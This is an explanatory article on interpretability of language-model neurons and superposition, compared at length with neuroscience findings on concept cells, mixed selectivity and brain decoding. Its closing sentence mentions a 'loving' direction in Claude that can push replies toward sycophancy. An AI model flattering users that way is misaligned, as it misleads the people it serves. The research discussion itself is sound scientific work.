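Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model's output toward "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the prompts that activate it. Its published automatic explanation describes only when the neuron is active and doesn't mention the name.

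In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view, with two reservations. First, the J-lens can show only what fits in a single token, so it could miss a second contribution that doesn't. Second, a clean output is not always a concept in the usual sense. The two Johns share only their name, so neuron 2760 seems to carry a word rather than an idea. A neuron that added "love" for both wedding vows and tennis scores would also count as clean.

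Shone and Dunlap also addressed two older objections to neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answered the objection that each layer might use its own coordinates, making neurons in different layers impossible to compare. They also confirmed the second objection, that models spread facts over many neurons, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the spread did not make them unreadable.

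This last finding matters when searching for a particular concept, because 50 neurons may each have one clear role connected with affection while none has high recall for love. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than trained classifiers. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Single neurons are therefore useful when labels are lacking, but a probe that combines many neurons will often find a concept more reliably.

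### What counts as one job

The 90% depends on how finely researchers divide up jobs. Suppose a neuron responds to wedding vows, lullabies and the word "darling". It has one job if these all count as affection, but three if romance, parenthood and endearments count separately. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact share depends on the threshold, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. He offers the 90% as a rough indication, and included it partly because early readers felt lost without a number.

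The count also depends on whether weak activations are included. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including them broadens what it represents. Cammarata says weak activations mostly add related things. When only strong activations were counted, the share of neurons that were not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97% in small samples. The tools could also make a neuron look less coherent than it was. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated firings came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text.

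These explanations are reasonable, but a standard this flexible could make almost any neuron look clean. Korznikov's group got convincing labels even for sparse autoencoders with partly random weights. It would help if people labelled neurons and random directions by rules fixed in advance, without knowing which were which. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

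Other researchers doubt that the result changes much even if it holds. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

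Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. A label describes what one neuron does. To understand a computation, researchers also need to know how neurons work together, and two layers of 4,096 neurons have nearly 17 million possible pairs between them. Attention isn't made of these neurons. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the good news is limited and not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

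### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity result comes from one model, so inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep active per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed more active neurons, but these were a smaller share of their total.

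| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

As Gemma 3 models got larger, the share of neurons used for a single token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest model uses 286,000 neurons for a single token, and a person reading one label per second would need more than three days to go through them.

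These counts don't measure how readable each neuron is, so they don't show that the neurons are unclean. The comparison is also slightly stricter for larger models because these usually start with a lower loss, which makes 2.9% a smaller absolute amount. The test does show that clean neurons alone would not make a large model easy to understand. Researchers would still need ways to group neurons or to leave out most of them for a given question. The post credits Transluce, the organisation behind the Llama neuron explanations, with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful. On the benchmark for subject-verb agreement discussed earlier, about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour.

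Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that is always on, besides those the router picks, and Tigges's group left it untouched in the Goodfire study. inneratom-ai found that if that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the limit, which is still sparse, but less so than 7.8%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly numbers, the expert's neurons will respond mostly to numbers, even if they would also respond to other text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens in place of the router, which means that much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not hold for the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert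 depends much less on the token's identity.

The choice of test texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations are most valuable for unfamiliar inputs, where models may behave unexpectedly. It recommends tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should help us predict what a model will do better than reading the prompt would. The texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus slightly address this objection, but an agent wrote them to fit the explanations, so they test what researchers already expect.

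The three studies are not fully independent. Two come from Goodfire and share an author, and the third comes from a programme run by Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. These ties are no reason to dismiss the results, because the main measurements used open models and inneratom-ai has already shown that outsiders can check some of them.

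### What is left of superposition

If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, the best-known examples of superposition are not actually superposition. But the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, since a model can have superposition without polysemantic neurons.

Clean neurons would make superposition in the residual stream hard to avoid. The largest GPT-2 has 192 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream. If most neurons had distinct functions, their output vectors would have to overlap, unless nearly all of them duplicated one another. A model might avoid superposition if the same direction had a different meaning in each layer, but Shone and Dunlap found that outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers.

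The toy networks of Elhage's group still show that superposition can happen. The studies of neurons have weakened a narrower idea, that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same one. The evidence against this idea is strongest for image models, where Cammarata varied the size of the network and watched neurons become broader or narrower. For language models, the evidence is a preliminary audit and tests on a few models, which makes neurons worth studying but doesn't rule out arbitrary mixtures.

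A neuron may also be clean and still match no human concept. A commenter on the same post imagines a researcher who knows little about thermodynamics looking at a direction that tracks entropy. The examples would seem unrelated, although they share a precise quantity. The V-shape neuron is a simple case, because researchers could see what the cats and the cars shared only after they stopped looking for objects. Some of the neurons that respond to affectionate text may likewise follow a distinction that nobody has a word for, and a researcher searching for "love" would record them as noise.

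## How far the comparison with neuroscience holds

Neuroscientists debated whether single cells carry readable concepts decades before anyone asked the same about language models. In 1972, the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a neuron doctrine for perception, in which only a few neurons in a large population are active at any moment, and each active neuron stands for something about as specific as a word's meaning. The rival view is that brains use population codes, in which each neuron responds to many things and only the pattern across many neurons identifies any one of them. Interpretability researchers face much the same choice between neurons and directions, and many of their methods resemble those used in neuroscience.

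### The Jennifer Aniston cell

A "grandmother cell" would be a neuron that responds only to one familiar person, such as your grandmother. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuroscientists Lettvin and Konorski came up with versions of this idea at almost the same time in the 1960s, but it was hard to test without recordings from single human neurons.

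The most famous recordings are in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The study involved eight epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains, placed solely to help doctors find where their seizures began. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, animals, buildings and objects. The researchers quickly identified the pictures that had triggered a response, then showed the patient several different pictures of the same people or things.

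One cell in a patient's hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It fired about five times per picture and hardly responded to the other 80 pictures. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, which share no visual feature that could explain the response.

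Eighty pictures are a small sample of what a person can recognise. If the Aniston cell responded to 3.7% of all other things, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no response to 80 random pictures. If the person can recognise 10,000 people, places and objects, the test can't rule out that about 370 of them would activate the cell.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues don't claim to have found grandmother cells, partly because responsive cells were so easy to find. They recorded 993 "units", each a single neuron or a few neurons whose signals they couldn't separate, and 132 of these responded to at least one of 94 pictures. If each unit responded to exactly one of 10,000 things, only about nine should have responded. The researchers chose some pictures after interviewing the patients, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

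Of the 51 units that responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing, eight responded this way to two different things. Six of these eight were mixtures of neurons, so the two responses may have come from different neurons. Only two of the 30 single neurons responded to two things.

In other recordings, single cells responded to pairs that seem related. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that fired for Oprah Winfrey's picture, written name and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. *A theory of the brain* mentions one cell that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but no other landmarks, and another that responded to a spider and a snake but no other animals.

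These cells resemble the language-model neurons that Cammarata describes as responding mainly to one concept and also to a few related ones. It is similarly hard to count their concepts, since a cell that responds to Aniston and Kudrow has two if we count people and perhaps one if we count television series. But researchers can search far more widely in a model. Tigges and colleagues compared their neurons' responses with those to 10 billion tokens of text, while a patient may have only half an hour to look at pictures. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* notes that its unresponsive cells might have counted as concept cells if the patients had seen the right concept. Of its 314 cells that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the matching written name.

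### When mixing helps

In many brain areas, neurons respond to combinations of things, such as a particular object during a particular task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to research on the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and short-term memory.

A simple case shows why such neurons can be useful. Suppose a monkey sees object A or B during a recall or recognition task. It should release a bar when it sees A in the recognition task or B in the recall task, and keep holding the bar otherwise.

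| Situation | Object neuron | Task neuron | Combination neuron | Release the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| A, recognition | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| B, recall | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B, recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

A cell that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold can't get all four answers right from the object and task neurons alone. The truth probes had the same problem with the word "not". With the combination neuron, the rule is easy:

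score = object + task − 2 × combination

The score is 1 when the monkey should release the bar and 0 when it shouldn't. There are 16 ways to sort four situations into "yes" and "no". A weighted sum of the first two neurons can produce 14 of them, and adding the third makes all 16 possible.

In 2013, neuroscientists tested this idea on recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects in order, in either a recall or a recognition task, which gave 24 possible situations. Many of the neurons responded to combinations of aspects of the task. The researchers estimated that weighted sums of such neurons' activity could split the 24 situations into two groups in all of the roughly 16.8 million possible ways. Simulated neurons that each followed only one aspect of the task allowed fewer than 256 of these splits. The higher estimate is partly an extrapolation,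 because the researchers had to add artificial neurons based on the real ones to reach it.

When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, both objects were as easy to decode as on correct trials, but the neural activity had fewer dimensions. The lost dimensions came from the part of the neurons' responses that depended on combinations. This is a correlation, so the loss may not have caused the mistakes, but it suggests that successful decoding can miss what matters for behaviour.

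It is less clear how common such neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, a study of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, found only limited selectivity of this kind in either area.

The result is a good reason not to treat every mixed neuron in a language model as a defect. A neuron that fires only when praise and negation occur together would help later layers classify "not a good film". However, the argument doesn't cover all polysemantic neurons. The monkeys' neurons responded to things that were present together and jointly determined the right action, but the neuron that responded to both academic citations and Korean text mixes things that seldom have to be combined. Superposition might explain such a neuron, but it saves dimensions, whereas mixed selectivity uses more of them.

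### Reading patterns from brain scans

Few people have electrodes in their brains, so most studies of human brain activity use scanners. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Early studies looked for voxels that responded most to a category, such as faces. In 2001, *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, by Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, instead examined the whole pattern of responses across voxels.

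In "Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex", Haxby et al. (2001) scanned the brains of six people who were viewing faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless images. They divided each person's data in half and compared the patterns of brain activity. For example, they checked whether the pattern for chairs in one half was more similar to the pattern for chairs in the other half than to the pattern for shoes. This method identified the right category in 96% of pairwise comparisons, while guessing would be right in 50%. When they left out all the voxels that responded most to either category in a pair, accuracy was still 94%. Within the small region that responded most to faces, accuracy was 83%.

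Haxby and colleagues concluded that the brain's representations of faces and objects are spread out and overlap. Similarly, removing one direction from a model's activations often leaves enough information for a new probe to detect the concept. Neither result shows which parts of the system use the information. Cowell and Cottrell applied pattern analysis to one layer of an artificial network and got results that fit both the Haxby study and another brain study that seemed to contradict it, so the same network could appear to support either study's account.

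*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises what it calls the decoder's dictum, the principle that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Researchers often defend the dictum by saying that a linear classifier is simple enough that a neuron could do something similar with its inputs. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even a linear classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

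Their best example compares two visual areas. V5/MT+ specialises in detecting motion, and most of its cells respond to a particular direction, while fewer than half the cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI study, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Accuracy was therefore a misleading guide to which area specialises in motion. Failed decoding can also mislead. In monkeys, fMRI patterns in one region didn't reveal which face an animal was seeing, although recordings from single neurons there clearly did.

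Part of this problem doesn't arise in models. An fMRI voxel combines the activity of a great many neurons, and a classifier may exploit how the scanner happens to sample them, whereas a probe reads the exact numbers that the next layer receives. It is also more plausible that a linear probe resembles the system's own reading in a transformer, because the layers read the residual stream through matrix multiplication. Still, the next layer's weights may be quite different from the probe's, so decoding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it, as was also true for ELMo and BERT.

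Ritchie and colleagues suggest strengthening the case for representation by using a psychological model to link the arrangement of brain patterns to behaviour. In studies of object recognition, for instance, people responded faster when the brain pattern was further from a classifier's boundary between two categories. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard are also sceptical, and in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* they raise four conceptual objections to inferring representation from such patterns. Model researchers could borrow this behavioural test, for example by checking whether a film review's distance from a positivity probe's boundary predicts how confidently the model recommends the film. They can also change the probe's score directly, which gives stronger evidence.

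### Emotions without a region of their own

For many years, researchers tried to match each emotion to a brain region, for example fear to the amygdala and disgust to the insula. In 2012, Lindquist and colleagues reviewed brain-scan studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. According to *The embodied brain*, they found that every region active for one of these emotions was also active for at least one other. The active regions formed six networks, none of which was specific to one emotion.

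Emotions that share brain regions can still produce different patterns of activity across them. Suppose fear produces an activity of 2 in one region and 1 in another, while anger produces 1 and 2. Neither region is specific to fear, but comparing their activity distinguishes fear from anger. In the same way, a direction in a transformer's activations can represent a concept when no single neuron does.

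*A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (Wager, Kang and colleagues, 2015) looked for such patterns in 148 studies with 2,159 participants. They trained a statistical model on the locations of peak activity reported in each study to predict which of the same five emotions a new study was about. The model was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 43% for anger to 86% for fear.

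The studies also differed in how they evoked emotions. Half of the sadness studies used pictures, compared with 90% of the fear studies, so a classifier could do fairly well by recognising pictures. Knowing only the type of stimulus gave 32% accuracy. When the researchers controlled for this difference, their model was still 61% accurate, so the shortcut explains little of the result. However, two standard classifiers reached only 35% and 33% on the same data, so the result depended heavily on the method. The model also classified whole studies, which is easier than telling what one person feels at a given moment.

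Wager's group argues that emotions have no circuits of their own and arise from general processes such as perception, memory and the regulation of the body. Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues (2022), in *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory*, likewise report a common neural basis across emotion categories. But *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* says the interpretation of these meta-analyses is still disputed, so model researchers have no settled account from neuroscience to test.

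These brain studies help only a little with the two running examples. Love was not among the five emotions, and happiness was the only pleasant one. A pattern for happiness could therefore be a pattern for pleasantness, the same ambiguity that affected the early "Love" minus "Hate" vector in GPT-2. Claude's 171 emotion directions allow finer comparisons. Still, the brain studies raise the possibility that "loving" in a model might combine pleasantness, care and closeness, each with its own direction, with nothing specific to love left over. Researchers could test this by removing those three directions from activations and checking whether a new probe can still tell love from friendship or kindness.

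### Single neurons and the meanings of words

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex while people listened to sentences and stories. Some of the neurons responded selectively to words with related meanings. Their responses depended on the surrounding sentence as well as the word's sound, so they could differ for "sun" and "son". The combined activity of a group of these neurons predicted the broad category of the word a person was hearing.

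*Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* reports that some neurons in the same part of the brain, the prefrontal cortex, encoded the form of words that people were about to say, including their sounds and syllables. The two studies make it worth checking whether any unit that seems to represent love responds to the idea or to the word. Llama's "John" neuron, for example, seems to respond to the word.

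The comparison is limited because Jamali's group decoded broad categories, and love is much narrower. Researchers can also give a model thousands of sentences that use "love" about tennis, cheese or a child, which nobody would ask a patient to sit through. They can therefore test the difference between the word and the idea much more thoroughly in models than in people.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

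Nobody has a complete account of the brain to check these methods against, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried common neuroscience methods on a device that engineers fully understand. They simulated all 3,510 active transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it started the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation gave them an exact wiring diagram and a perfect record of every transistor's activity.

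| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the games needed in order to start | These transistors do simple operations, such as addition, and belong to no game |
| Compare activity with screen brightness | Some transistors with strong "tuning" to brightness | The tuned transistors examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
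| Average the activity in each area | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are side effects of the computation |
| Reduce all the activity to six components | Components that match the chip's clock and its read–write signal | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

Each result is true, and most would look promising in a paper about the brain. But none of them led to the explanation that engineering students learn, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and other circuits, and these circuits carry out a program's instructions.

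Each method resembles one used in model research. Disabling transistors is like switching off neurons or latents, comparing activity with brightness is like looking for a neuron's strongest examples, and the six components are like a dictionary of features. The study gives serious reason to doubt that better data alone will solve the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the goal of interpretability to a very precise MRI that would fully reveal how a model works. Jonas and Kording had perfectly precise data but were still far from understanding the chip.

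But the chip differs from a language model in ways that weaken the warning. Its transistors are general-purpose parts, and the game is in the software. Training shapes a language model's weights to predict text, so there is more reason to expect some of its parts to specialise in the content of that text. The blog essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* stresses how simple the training objective of language models is compared with the abilities they develop.

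Steering also tests whether activating a part produces the expected effect, not just whether the part is necessary. Disabling a "Donkey Kong transistor" stops *Donkey Kong* from starting, but many kinds of damage could do that. The label would have been much more convincing if switching on some transistors while the chip ran *Space Invaders* had made elements of *Donkey Kong* appear. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge latent had roughly that effect on Claude. Most evidence about concepts in models is weaker, and a direction can work for steering even if the model doesn't normally use it.

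Jonas and Kording's suggestions apply well to models. They recommend experiments that isolate one computation, better theories of what to look for, and methods that search for levels of organisation. They also recommend testing methods on artificial systems with known answers, as Korznikov's group did with sparse autoencoders.

### What makes a model easier to study, and what makes it different

Researchers can record every neuron in a model at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. These are large advantages over experiments on brains, and Anthropic listed them when it announced its first results with sparse autoencoders. Quian Quiroga's group recorded an average of 47 units per session, from brains with about 86 billion neurons. Someone studying the largest GPT-2 can record all of its roughly 307,000 MLP neurons on as many texts as they like.

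Experiments on models are also easier to repeat. The Aniston cell fired an average of 4.85 times per picture of the actress, with a standard deviation of 3.59, so the researchers showed each picture six times. A model that reads the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Researchers can therefore change one word or number and attribute any sizeable difference to that change. Other areas of a damaged brain may also take over a lost function. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, although other parts of the network may already be able to do the same job.

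Many of the differences between brains and transformers affect what a finding means. Brain cells communicate mainly through spikes, and researchers have to choose a period over which to count them. For the Aniston cell, this was 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared. An artificial neuron has one number per token, so no such choice is needed. Neurons in the brain also receive input mainly from the cells they connect to, whereas every layer of a transformer can read the whole residual stream. The brain has no obvious counterpart to that stream, so findings about a "direction in the residual stream" don't translate simply into neuroscience.

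Brains and transformers also carry information over time differently. A brain has a continually changing state and incomplete memories of earlier moments, while a transformer stores results for each earlier token in its context and can retrieve them through attention. This could be why Sofroniew's group found no direction for a lasting emotional state. A neuroscientist who expected a mood to persist in the activity itself might look for a continuous signal that a transformer doesn't need.

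For love, the most important difference between people and language models is probably that people have bodies. Human emotions involve hormones, heart rate and the body's use of energy, and Wager's group treats the regulation of the body as one of the processes that give rise to emotions. A direction for love in a model could match how people write about love without corresponding to much of what happens in someone who feels it. The direction would still be a real part of the model, but this difference is a reason not to infer feelings from a resemblance to brain data.

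### Which lessons carry over

In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues argue for studying artificial networks with the frameworks and methods of neuroscience. Other researchers think comparisons between artificial networks and brains often mislead. In 2022, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that image-recognition networks can predict brain activity well while sharing little with human vision, because the tests rarely check which features make the predictions work. Goldenberg and Gross similarly object to "functional emotions" because two systems can share some effects of emotion but differ in most other respects. Even Dehaene and Naccache, who welcomed the finding of a workspace in Claude, listed several ways it differs from the brain's.

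The sceptics are right that conclusions about language models can't rest on how brains are built. A brain cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston is not evidence that a model has a neuron for her, nor does the lack of a brain region for fear suggest that a model lacks a direction for it. Warnings about method carry over much better, because they depend on the logic of the experiment rather than the system being studied. A classifier can exploit a shortcut in brain scans or in activations, and testing only a few examples can make a cell or a latent look more specific than it is.

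The most useful thing to borrow from neuroscience may be a standard for what counts as an explanation. Jonas and Kording use a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr made famous, in which explaining a system means identifying what problem it solves, what procedure it follows, and how its parts carry out that procedure. For line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers have at least partial answers to all three, down to the attention heads that compare the character count with the line width. For "loving" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they have found a direction and some of its effects, but they haven't traced how later layers turn it into a kinder or more sycophantic reply.
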